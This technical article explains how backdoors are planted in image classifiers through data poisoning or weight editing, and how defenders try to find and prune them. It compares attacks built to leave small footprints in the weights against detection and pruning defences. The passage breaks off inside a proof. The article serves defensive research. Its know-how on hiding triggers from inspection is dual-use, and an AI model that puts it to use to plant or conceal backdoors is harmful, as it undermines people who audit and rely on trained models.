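# Finding and removing backdoors by inspecting a network's neurons and weights, and whether adaptive attacks defeat it

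## Backdoored networks and what a defender can see

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a trigger, which is a change to the input that an attacker chose in advance. On other inputs, the network behaves like a normal one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a detector for US traffic signs that classified more than 90 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small image, about the size of a Post-it note, appeared on the sign. With a yellow square as the trigger, the detector's average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for one trained without the backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

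Some defenses try to remove such a backdoor by examining the network's neurons and weights and switching off those that seem to carry the hidden behavior. This can work only if the defender can locate the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the defense has a strong incentive to make that difficult.

### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a grid of pixel brightness values, and outputs a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The classifier computes these probabilities through a series of layers, each of which takes the numbers from the previous layer and produces new ones.

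Layers consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that image. The function is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron can therefore have zero activation on one image and a large activation on another. During training, an algorithm goes through labeled images and gradually adjusts the weights and biases to bring the network's predictions closer to the labels. These values stay fixed after training, so later differences in activations come from the images.

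A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. The grid of activations that one filter produces is a channel. Papers on backdoors often call a channel a "neuron" because their methods inspect and remove whole channels.

The handwritten-digit classifier that Gu and colleagues used is small enough to follow from end to end. Sixteen filters, each 5 by 5, turn an image of 28 by 28 pixels into 16 channels of 24 by 24 activations, and averaging over small blocks shrinks each channel to 12 by 12. Another 32 filters, each applied to all 16 channels, produce 32 channels of 8 by 8, which are then shrunk to 4 by 4. A layer of 512 neurons takes all of these activations as input, and a last layer of ten neurons gives the probability of each digit.

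Larger networks usually add batch normalization, which uses figures from training to subtract a channel's average and divide by its spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. The learned scale can amplify or dampen a channel, so any estimate of the channel's sensitivity has to account for it.

Much of the evidence on backdoors comes from small images. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, with each image 32 pixels square. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that over 73 percent of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. ImageNet-1K, a much harder dataset with a thousand classes, appeared in only about 20 percent of the papers.

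### Triggers, target classes and poisoned data

The target class is the label the attacker wants the network to give inputs that carry the trigger. The trigger can be a patch in a corner of the image, a second image mixed faintly into the whole picture, or a distortion too slight for a person to notice.

Most attackers plant the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to some training images, and the network learns to associate it with the target class while also learning its normal task. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes the labels of those images to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct, which makes the poisoned images harder to spot by eye.

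The poisoning rate is the number of altered images divided by the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, an attacker alters 2,500 images at a rate of 5 percent, a common choice in experiments, and 150 at 0.3 percent. Rates are not directly comparable between the two labeling strategies, because a clean-label attacker can alter only images that already belong to the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so altering 5 percent of the training set means altering half the target class. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of equal size, so the clean-label rate cannot exceed 1 percent. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), a measurement study of ten attacks, therefore used 0.7 percent on that dataset.

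Gu and colleagues first imagine a backdoored classifier as two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the classification when the trigger is present. A real attacker usually cannot add a network, because the user decides the number and size of the layers. The experiments showed that an attacker can instead build the backdoor into an ordinary classifier by choosing its weights. The same layers then classify images and detect the trigger, so pruning depends on how well the two functions can be separated.

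### Who the attacker is

Some attackers alter only the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a particularly weak attacker of this kind, such as an insider on a company's data-collection team, who doesn't know the network's design or the rest of the training set and can add only a small number of images. In their tests on face recognition, with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000 made the system mistake wearers for a person the attacker had chosen more than 90 percent of the time.

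Other attackers supply the finished network. Gu and colleagues describe users who lack computing power and send a network's design to an outside trainer, who returns the weights, and users who download a trained network from a public repository and adapt it. The attacker can poison the data, change the training procedure or set weights by hand, as long as the network has the agreed design and passes the user's accuracy check. Adapting the network does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean images of Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 percent.

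Researchers call this second situation a supply-chain attack. Chen and colleagues considered it the less realistic assumption because access to someone else's model is hard to get. That argument is weaker when users download their models from strangers, the practice that worried Gu and colleagues.

Whether an attacker poisons the training data or supplies the network matters a great deal for any defense that inspects neurons and weights. An attacker who only poisons training images influences the weights indirectly and has to accept whatever traces training leaves. A supplier can run the same tests as a defender and change the network before handing it over. Evidence that a defense stops data poisoning is therefore not evidence that it stops a supplier.

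### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy and attack success rate describe how a backdoored network behaves. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly. If a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the network labels 940 correctly, its clean accuracy is 94 percent. To measure the attack success rate when the target class is "bird", the tester leaves out the 100 birds, adds the trigger to the other 900 images and counts how many the network labels "bird". If it labels 882 of them "bird", the attack success rate is 98 percent.

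Excluding the birds matters most after a repair. Suppose the network no longer reacts to the trigger and mistakes 9 of the 900 other images for birds, as any classifier might. The attack success rate is then 1 percent. If the tester had included the birds and the network had recognized 95 of them, the count would be 104 out of 1,000, and a harmless network would appear to have a success rate above 10 percent. Not all papers exclude the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), defines the rate over the whole test distribution, including the target class.

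There is also no agreed threshold for calling a backdoor removed. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) counts an attack as defeated when its success rate falls below 60 percent. By that rule, a defense succeeds even if the network still sends 500 of the 900 triggered images to the target class. Few people would want to deploy such a network, so the success rates are more informative than the verdict.

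A user who checks only clean accuracy will accept the backdoored network. Gu and colleagues trained a separate backdoored digit classifier for each of the 90 possible pairs of a true digit and a false label. Their error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the network trained without a backdoor. On triggered images, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.91 percent of the time.

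### What the defender has, and what the defender can do

Inspection defenses assume that the defender has the finished network, can read every weight, and can run any image through it and record the activations. Nearly 60 percent of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed start after training is over. Someone who can only send images to a remote service and read its answers cannot use inspection defenses.

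The defender usually also has a small set of clean images. Of the 17 defenses that Xu and Koffas tested, most used 1 percent of the training data (500 images for CIFAR-10) and a few used 5 percent (2,500 images). One pruning method used no images because it works from the weights alone. Abad and colleagues describe a trusted clean set as a standard assumption of the field, but randomly sampling a poisoned training set would not meet it. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, about 25 of 500 sampled images would carry the trigger.

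The defender does not have the trigger, and usually does not know the target class or whether the network has a backdoor. Measurements that require the trigger are useful for research on backdoors, but the defender cannot compute them.

Defenders may want quite different things from the same network:

- In model detection, the defender decides whether the network contains a backdoor, and can reject it if so.
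- In input detection, the defender keeps the network in service and screens individual images for a trigger.
- In repair, which many papers call mitigation, the defender changes the network so that the trigger stops working.

Abbasi and colleagues also list reconstructing the trigger, which is often a step toward detection or repair, and certification, meaning a proof that covers a restricted family of triggers. A detector has to catch backdoors without raising too many false alarms. A repair has to lower the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy high. Repair doesn't require detection, so the defender can apply it to every incoming network, but any resulting loss of accuracy then also affects networks without backdoors.

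Pruning and fine-tuning are the two main ways to repair a network. Pruning switches off chosen neurons or channels by setting their weights to zero and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the outcome depends on choosing the right ones. Fine-tuning trains the received network further, usually on the small clean set. It can change weights throughout the network, so the defender doesn't need to know which ones carry the backdoor. Fine-tuning always needs data, but pruning doesn't if the defender can identify the channels to remove from the weights alone. Some methods prune first and then fine-tune to recover lost accuracy.

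### The attacks that serve as test cases

Researchers test these defenses against a fairly stable set of published attacks. The table follows the classification by Tajalli and colleagues. "BadNets" here means the patch attack named after the 2017 paper.

| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small fixed patch | Training data |
| Blend | Second image mixed into the whole picture | Training data |
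| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | Training process |
| BppAttack | Coarser color values (quantization) | Training process |
| Narcissus | Computer-optimized pattern | Training data |
| Adap-Blend | Second image mixed into the whole picture | Training data |
| DFBA | Small patch | Weights of a finished network |
| Grond | Computer-optimized faint pattern | Training process |

Narcissus and Grond are clean-label attacks. Grond, introduced by Xu and Koffas, is designed to leave few conspicuous traces in the weights. Adap-Blend uses the same kind of trigger as Blend, but is designed to make the network's internal representations of triggered and clean images overlap. DFBA requires no training data because the attacker edits an already trained network.

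Training a network with a known backdoor attack does not guarantee a working backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, with a 5 percent poisoning rate for the attacks that poison data. Clean accuracy stayed between 93.4 and 94.7 percent for all eight attacks, against 94.7 percent for a network without a backdoor. Seven attacks had success rates above 92 percent, but Adap-Blend reached only 53.9 percent. Xu and Koffas report 99.67 percent for Adap-Blend with the same architecture, dataset and poisoning rate, a large difference for two teams that share members. Results also varied between training runs. When Tajalli and colleagues repeated WaNet with different random seeds, its success rate ranged from 63.6 to 99.8 percent. If a defender finds little trace of a backdoor in a network where the attack has a low success rate, the network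 may never have fully learned the backdoor.

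## What it means for a backdoor to leave a footprint

A footprint is a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behavior. Tajalli and colleagues distinguish it from latent stealthiness, which is how hard it would be to tell a backdoored system from a clean one by any method. Nobody can measure latent stealthiness, because no set of tests can include those not yet invented. Researchers can only measure particular footprints, so another method may still find a backdoor that one defense misses.

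A footprint can also be large but useless to a defender, because measuring it usually requires information that only the attacker has. Of the 16 metrics that Tajalli and colleagues compared, only one, an upper bound on each channel's sensitivity (UCLC), can be computed from the network's weights alone. The other 15 require clean images and either the trigger or the poisoned training images.

### Footprints in the image, the representations and the parameters

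The input footprint is the difference between an image and the same image with the trigger added. Which attack has the larger footprint depends on the metric. On CIFAR-100, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the BadNets patch changes values by as much as 0.84, while BppAttack, which coarsens the colors of the whole picture, never changes a value by more than about 0.02. But the changes added up over the whole image are larger for BppAttack, at 24.3 compared with 13.3 for BadNets.

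A backdoor's footprint in the internal representations is the difference between how the network encodes triggered and clean images. Researchers usually look for it in the activations just before the final classification layer, which in ResNet-18 are 512 numbers per image. The footprint is large if the triggered images form their own cluster. The silhouette score, a common measure of this separation, is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. On CIFAR-10, with 0.3 percent of the training data poisoned, Tajalli and colleagues measured scores of 0.36 for BadNets and 0.05 for Adap-Patch, a relative of Adap-Blend that uses small patches as triggers. Both backdoors worked more than 90 percent of the time.

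A backdoor leaves a large footprint in the parameters if it relies on a few channels or weights that are unusually sensitive to the trigger or have an unusually strong influence on the output. Measuring the representations doesn't replace measuring the parameters, because two networks can arrange the same images in similar clusters using quite different channels.

### The five premises behind pruning

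The case for finding a backdoor inside a network and pruning it rests on five premises:

1. The trigger changes something inside the network.
2. A few neurons carry most of that change.
3. A defender can locate those neurons without having the trigger.
4. The neurons stand out from the variation found in clean networks.
5. Switching them off costs little clean accuracy.

A trigger that changes the prediction must also change activations inside the network. An attacker can't avoid this, even with a very faint trigger. With fixed weights, each layer's activations depend only on its input. If a clean image and its triggered copy produced identical activations throughout one layer, all later layers would also compute identical values, and the prediction would stay the same. In ResNets, where shortcuts carry activations around some layers, the argument applies to the layer and its shortcut taken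 together.

We cannot infer from this argument how many neurons take part. Suppose that, on a clean image, the target class's score is 8 points below the leading score. When the trigger appears, one neuron could supply the missing 8 points, or 512 neurons could supply about 0.016 points each. The prediction would be the same, but only in the one-neuron case could a defender remove the backdoor by switching off a single neuron. Abbasi and colleagues include both possibilities in their classification of attacks, which ranges from "neuron hijacking" to encodings spread across layers and filters. Only experiments can show which one an attack produces, whether a defender can find the neurons, whether they look abnormal, and how much removing them harms the network.

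*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why training would build a trigger detector. It analyzes a model small enough to solve exactly, a single neuron that adds a weighted sum of its inputs to the square of one learned feature. If the feature is a direction at right angles to the trigger, training on poisoned data gives the squared term a weight of exactly zero, because the feature cannot help recognize the trigger. When training could also adjust the feature, the feature turned toward the trigger and reached between 60 and 95 percent of the greatest possible overlap. The neuron became a trigger detector because detecting the trigger reduced the training error.

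Clean accuracy barely changes in this model. For small poisoning rates, the change is roughly proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so halving the share cuts the change to about a quarter. This is consistent with backdoored networks passing accuracy checks in practice. But we can't infer from a one-neuron model whether a network with thousands of neurons would use a few or many of them to detect the trigger.

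### Trigger-activated change

To see which channels respond to a trigger, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced trigger-activated change, or TAC. The researcher runs an image through the network with and without the trigger, records the channel's activations both times and measures the distance between the two recordings. TAC is the average distance over a set of images:

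TACₖ = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖Fₖ(xᵢ) − Fₖ(xᵢ′)‖₂

Here xᵢ is one of n clean images, xᵢ′ is the same image with the trigger, Fₖ gives the activations of channel k, and the double bars mean Euclidean length. Suppose a channel has four activations, which are 0, 1, 0 and 2 on a clean image and 3, 1, 4 and 2 on the same image with the trigger. The differences are 3, 0, 4 and 0, and their length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the length for a second image is 7, the channel's TAC over the two images is the average, 6.

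Zheng and colleagues computed TAC for a ResNet-18 they had trained on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack. In some layers, a few channels had far higher values than the rest. This was a single network with an easily visible trigger, but Xu, Koffas and colleagues later applied TAC to a wider range of attacks. They plotted it for 512 neurons per network and found substantially higher values in backdoored networks than in clean ones.

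The comparison with clean networks is necessary because TAC is not zero in a network without a backdoor. The trigger changes the image, so it changes activations in any network, and a larger trigger changes them more. Tajalli and colleagues correct for this by dividing each channel's TAC by that of the corresponding channel in a clean network trained on the same data. A ratio near 1 would mean that the trigger changes the channel's activation no more than it would without a backdoor. The correction is rough because channel 7 in one trained network may not have the same function as channel 7 in another.

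TAC also varies between training runs. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with five random seeds each, TAC typically varied by about 17 percent, so small differences between two networks mean little. Values from different papers are not always comparable either, because some papers define TAC differently. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) averages the signed differences, so an increase of 3 on one image and a decrease of 3 on another cancel out. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also keeps the signs, which makes it possible to compare the directions in which two triggers push a language model's activations.

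None of these versions is a defense, because the defender does not have the trigger. Zheng and colleagues present TAC as a way to study backdoors. In practice, it is useful for testing scores that a defender could compute. A researcher who plants a backdoor knows the trigger, so they can compute TAC for every channel and check whether such a score picks out the same channels.

### Pruning with the answer key

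Xu, Koffas and colleagues used TAC to test whether backdoors can be removed in principle. For ten existing attacks, they zeroed the weights of every neuron whose TAC exceeded a threshold, and tried a range of thresholds. For each attack, at least one threshold gave a low attack success rate while clean accuracy stayed high.

This is good evidence that, in those ten attacks, the backdoor depended on a limited set of neurons that the network didn't need for clean images. If those neurons had also been essential for clean images, pruning at any threshold low enough to stop the attack would have reduced clean accuracy. Xu, Koffas and colleagues saw that kind of drop when they pruned neurons by TAC in networks backdoored with their own attack, Grond.

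The test used the trigger to rank the neurons, and the researchers could see both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy at each threshold. A real defender has no triggered images, so they can measure clean accuracy but not the success rate, and can't tell when to stop pruning. The result therefore doesn't show that a defender without the trigger could find the right neurons, or that those neurons would look unusual to them. Ordinary pruning methods were less reliable, and four of them left an average attack success rate of 84.5 percent on a network with the Narcissus backdoor.

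*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that pruning can always remove a backdoor with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. It describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses over time. The researchers pruned neurons starting with those that fired least often on clean inputs, and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. In three of the tested combinations of dataset and network, the attack success rate did not change. The two largest drops were 25 and 28 percentage points, with standard errors of 14 and 27 points, so the researchers attribute them to differences between training runs.

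They suggest that the network learned the trigger with the same neurons it uses for clean inputs. That may be right, but the experiment ranked neurons by how little they activated on clean inputs, and ranking them by TAC might have found a group that could be removed. They also argue that we should expect this sharing because a clean-label attacker never modifies the weights directly. That cannot be the whole reason, because an attacker who poisons data with false labels doesn't modify them directly either.

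### Locating the neurons without the trigger

Iwahana and colleagues report that the neuron scores computed by existing defenses often agree poorly with TAC. They were proposing a competing method, so they had an interest in this finding. Their method shows what a defender might recover from clean images alone. It reconstructs TAC only in the last representation before classification, where the effects of all earlier layers come together.

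The problem is tractable because the final layer is linear. For each class, the method looks for the smallest single change to the representation that would push every clean image in the defender's set into that class. If wₖ and wⱼ are the final layer's weights for classes k and j, then, ignoring bias terms, the change s must satisfy (wₖ − wⱼ) · (h + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image's representation h. A standard optimization program can find the shortest such s. Backdoor training tends to make all other images easier to push into the target class, so a class with an unusually short s is the suspected target. On a backdoored ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the change computed for the true target class correlated strongly with the actual TAC values.

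The defender then fine-tunes the network to give images their correct labels even with this change added. The defender doesn't have to choose which neurons to switch off, so the repair can work even if the backdoor is spread over many of them. The method is less useful for pruning because it doesn't reveal which channels in earlier layers produced the change.

The method also assumes that the trigger changes the last representation only slightly. Iwahana and colleagues argue that this must be so because attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice. But a network's layers can amplify a faint signal, and the measurements by Tajalli and colleagues give little reason to expect small triggers to have small internal effects.

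### Attacks that are quiet in only one place

Tajalli and colleagues tested whether an attack with a small footprint in one place also has small footprints elsewhere. Their ten attacks were the eight in the table above, Adap-Patch, and DFST, which uses a style filter as its trigger. They trained or modified ResNet-18 networks for four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and Imagenette (ten classes of larger images). They ran nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates on each dataset. DFBA poisons no data, so it has only one configuration per dataset, making 76 configurations in total.

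The researchers computed the footprint metrics for each configuration and compared the resulting rankings. A rank correlation of +1 means two metrics put the configurations in the same order, −1 means the order is reversed, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship. The researchers aligned all metrics so that a higher value means a larger footprint. They calculated the correlations within each dataset before averaging them, because typical metric values differ a lot between datasets.

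Metrics of the same kind of footprint agreed fairly well, with average correlations of +0.69 for the input, +0.61 for the representations and +0.50 for the parameters. Between different kinds, agreement was much weaker:

| Footprints compared | Average within a dataset | All datasets pooled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Input and parameters | −0.28 | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
| Input and representations | −0.09 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
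| Representations and parameters | +0.42 | +0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |

The intervals are wide because the researchers resampled whole attacks, and there are only ten. They did this because configurations of the same attack share a trigger and much of their code. The negative correlation between input and parameters could be zero, so these results don't establish that fainter triggers cause larger footprints in the parameters. But they do count against assuming that an attack that is hard to see in the image will also be hard to find in the network.

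BppAttack is the clearest example. Its footprint averaged 0.15 in the input, 0.67 in the representations and 0.70 in the parameters, on a scale where 0 is the smallest footprint among the configurations for a dataset and 1 is the largest. Narcissus showed the opposite pattern, averaging 0.89 in the input and just under 0.4 in both the representations and the parameters. Someone who inspected only images would therefore be much more likely to notice Narcissus, while someone who inspected only channels would be more likely to notice BppAttack.

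Xu, Koffas and colleagues offer a possible explanation for cases like BppAttack. A faint trigger is a weak signal, so the network needs a more pronounced internal feature to change its prediction in response. The single-neuron model of Seddik and Seddik is consistent with this. In that model, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many images needs a trigger ten times as strong if the neuron cannot adapt its feature, but only about three times as strong if it can. Adapting the feature thus allows a weaker trigger, but leaves a neuron tuned to that trigger.

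The correlation of +0.42 between representations and parameters is more encouraging for defenders, since it suggests that an attack that separates triggered images from clean ones also tends to leave traces in particular channels. But part of the correlation comes from failed attacks, which leave little trace in either place. When Tajalli and colleagues kept only configurations with a success rate of at least 60 percent, the pooled correlation fell from +0.35 to +0.29. At that level, many attacks will be conspicuous in the representations or the parameters but not both. Adap-Patch, for example, averaged 0.23 in the representations, the lowest of the ten attacks, but 0.52 in the parameters.

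Adap-Patch often failed to produce a working backdoor, which could have explained its small footprint in the representations. The researchers therefore trained 14 more networks on CIFAR-10 in a configuration where the attack does work. All 15 networks, including the original, had attack success rates above 70 percent, and their silhouette scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. The 28 networks with other attacks scored at least 0.37. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because those networks had a poisoning rate of 5 percent and the Adap-Patch networks only 0.3 percent, and silhouette scores tend to be lower at lower rates. But at 0.3 percent, BadNets still scored 0.36 and Blend 0.28, so the poisoning rate alone does not explain the difference.

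All of these figures are relative, so the lowest-ranked of the ten attacks can still leave a large enough footprint for a defender to find. A high-ranked attack may stand out only to someone who has the trigger.

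## Inspecting activations: silent neurons, separate clusters and stimulated neurons

A defender without the trigger can still run clean images through a network and record each neuron's activation. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used such recordings to repair backdoored networks. They reasoned that a network must have spare capacity to learn a hidden second task, so the backdoor would probably occupy neurons that barely activate on clean images. In a face-recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger, they found neurons in the last convolutional layer that were nearly silent on clean faces and clearly active on triggered ones.

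### Pruning silent neurons

Fine-Pruning has four steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Switch off the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on, measuring clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean images.

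Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because removing channels from later layers has a larger effect on the network's behavior.

Suppose the last convolutional layer has five neurons, with the invented activations below. Before pruning, clean accuracy is 94 percent and the attack success rate is 98 percent. The defender is willing to lose up to 4 points of accuracy.

| Neuron removed | Average on clean images | Average on triggered images | Clean accuracy afterwards | Attack success rate afterwards |
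|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 94% | 98% |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 94% | 98% |
| C | 0.03 | 4.20 | 94% | 3% |
| D | 0.80 | 0.75 | 87% | 3% |
| E | 1.50 | 1.40 | (not reached) | (not reached) |

Removing A and B changes nothing, because neither neuron responds to either kind of image. Removing C stops the attack without reducing clean accuracy, so the defender can't tell that the attack has stopped. They have to keep pruning until accuracy falls and hope that they have already removed the backdoor neurons. Removing D lowers accuracy too much, so they keep the network that lacks only A, B and C.

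Liu and colleagues saw roughly the same three phases in real networks: pruning first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, then neurons that only the trigger activates, and finally neurons that clean inputs need. The first phase was long, and the attack success rate dropped sharply only after they had pruned between 68 and 82 percent of the layer's neurons, depending on the network. Pruning only half the layer would have left the backdoor largely intact.

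The table shows the attack success rates Liu and colleagues measured with pruning alone, fine-tuning alone and both together. For pruning alone, they stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4 percent.

| Network | No defense | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
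| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign figures are not directly comparable with the others because that attacker wanted any wrong label rather than a particular one. The success rate there is the share of the network's accuracy that the trigger destroys. Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and slightly raised it for the traffic-sign network.

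Fine-tuning alone did poorly on two of the networks. Liu and colleagues explain that if a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, its weights don't affect the error, so training doesn't change them. A silent backdoor neuron can therefore survive any amount of fine-tuning on clean data. Pruning removes those neurons, while fine-tuning can alter backdoor neurons that are also active on clean images.

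### Why a backdoor neuron need not be silent

The ranking in Fine-Pruning works only if the backdoor neurons are among the least active on clean images. This is a much stronger condition than the backdoor being concentrated in a few neurons. In the invented layer, suppose C averages 1.20 on clean images instead of 0.03, and still averages 4.20 on triggered ones. The defender now removes A, B and D, sees accuracy fall to 87 percent, and stops before reaching C, missing a backdoor that is just as concentrated as before.

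Because ReLU has no upper limit, a neuron like C can help classify clean images at lower activations and indicate the trigger at higher ones. For example, a neuron in the next layer could subtract 3 from C's activation and pass on only what is left above zero. That neuron would output 0 on a typical clean image and 1.2 on a typical triggered image.

Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that support the correct class. Such neurons would have a high TAC, but their high average activation on clean images would place them near the end of the pruning order.

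Liu and colleagues confirmed the problem by building an attack that confines normal classification and the backdoor to the same neurons, which defeated pruning alone. Fine-tuning still weakened that backdoor, because clean images activated those neurons. But they acknowledged that they could not rule out fine-tuning leaving a backdoor in place, since the network already classifies clean images well and a small adjustment may be enough to minimize the error.

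### Fine-Pruning on newer attacks

The 2018 results covered three attacks, all from the previous year or so. Seven years later, Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning against 12 published attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks that used poisoning altered 5 percent of the training data, and the defender had a clean set 5 percent the size of the training data. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the attacks, along with the results of fine-tuning alone.

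| Attack | No defense | Fine-Pruning | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 71.71% | 43.96% |
| Blend | 100% | 99.99% | 99.61% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 4.60% | 0.99% |
| BppAttack | 99.93% | 18.89% | 3.40% |
| Narcissus | 99.64% | 96.54% | 92.91% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.67% | 95.50% | 98.73% |
| DFBA | 100% | 0.03% | 10.10% |

Seven of the 12 attacks still succeeded more than 70 percent of the time after Fine-Pruning. They include BadNets and Blend, which date from 2017 and use conspicuous triggers. Neither attack requires knowledge of the defense, so adaptation doesn't explain why Fine-Pruning failed against them.

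We can't credit the low figure for WaNet to the removal of silent neurons, because fine-tuning alone did even better with only a fifth as much clean data. Fine-tuning alone also did better on BadNets. The DFBA result is better evidence for pruning, since that attack routes the backdoor through a single neuron in each layer it modifies, and Fine-Pruning almost eliminated the backdoor.

Pruning by TAC worked on all ten attacks in the earlier test, so Fine-Pruning's main weakness seems to be how it ranks neurons. Low activation on clean images poorly predicts which neurons carry the backdoor.

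### Looking for poisoned images instead of neurons

A defender who has the training data can record the network's activations on the poisoned images without knowing which images are poisoned. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses these activations to look for a group of images that the network assigns to a class for an unusual reason. A network labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because it detects that sign's features, but it labels a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because it detects a stop sign's features together with the trigger. The activations should therefore differ even though the label is the same.

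The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training image through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class, they compress these activations to about ten numbers per image. They then divide the class's images into two clusters using k-means, an algorithm that assigns each image to the cluster with the nearest average. The poisoned images should end up in one cluster and the genuine images in the other.

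K-means returns two clusters whether or not anything is wrong. In a clean class, it may separate dark images from bright ones. The defender therefore needs a way to decide whether a cluster is poisoned, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried several:

- Train a new network without the suspicious cluster, then use it to classify the images left out. Genuine images should mostly get their own label, and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from.
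- Compare the clusters' sizes. If an attacker can poison at most 15 percent of a class, a cluster holding less than that share is suspicious.
- Compute the silhouette score, which should be higher when the class really contains two groups.

The retraining test gave the clearest results. When the researchers left a poisoned cluster labeled "0" out of training, the new network assigned 90 percent of the cluster's images to their original class and 1 percent to "0". The other tests were less reliable. Clean classes sometimes split 30 to 70, nearly the same as one poisoned class, which split 29 to 71. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones, so no threshold would have sorted all of them correctly.

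Once the defender has found the poisoned images, they can delete them and retrain from scratch, or give them their correct labels and continue training. On handwritten digits, continued training took 14 passes through the relabeled images, while retraining took 80 passes through the full dataset. Activation clustering requires poisoned and genuine images of the same class to separate in the last hidden layer. The backdoor doesn't have to be concentrated in a few neurons, because the defender never has to work out which neurons carried it.

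In the original tests, with 10 percent of the digit data poisoned, the clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97 percent accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6 percent accurate, which shows that the separation came from what the network had learned. The method also found all the poisoned examples in the traffic sign and film review data.

Those datasets had few classes and conspicuous triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the representations no longer separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that work on unpoisoned networks, and reports that sets of clean images often had silhouette scores at least as high as sets that included triggered images. A network can evidently respond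 to a trigger without the triggered images forming a separate cluster.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also search each class for poisoned training images, but they give every image a score instead of dividing the class in two. They first find the direction in which the representations of the class vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. The score measures how far an image lies from the class average along that direction:

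τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(xᵢ) is the network's representation of image i, R̄ is the average representation over the class, and v is the direction of greatest variation, with length 1. If an image's difference from the average is (3, 1) and v is (1, 0), its score is 3² = 9. The defender assumes an upper limit on how many images an attacker could have poisoned, removes 1.5 times that many images from each class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains from scratch. With a limit of 250, the defender removes 375 images from each class and so always loses some genuine ones.

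This works if the poisoned images determine the direction of greatest variation. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the average representations of poisoned and clean images. The poisoned images add ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line connecting the two averages. If this is large compared with the natural variation among images, v will point roughly along that line, and the poisoned images will get high scores.

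Tran and colleagues prove that the following condition is sufficient:

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

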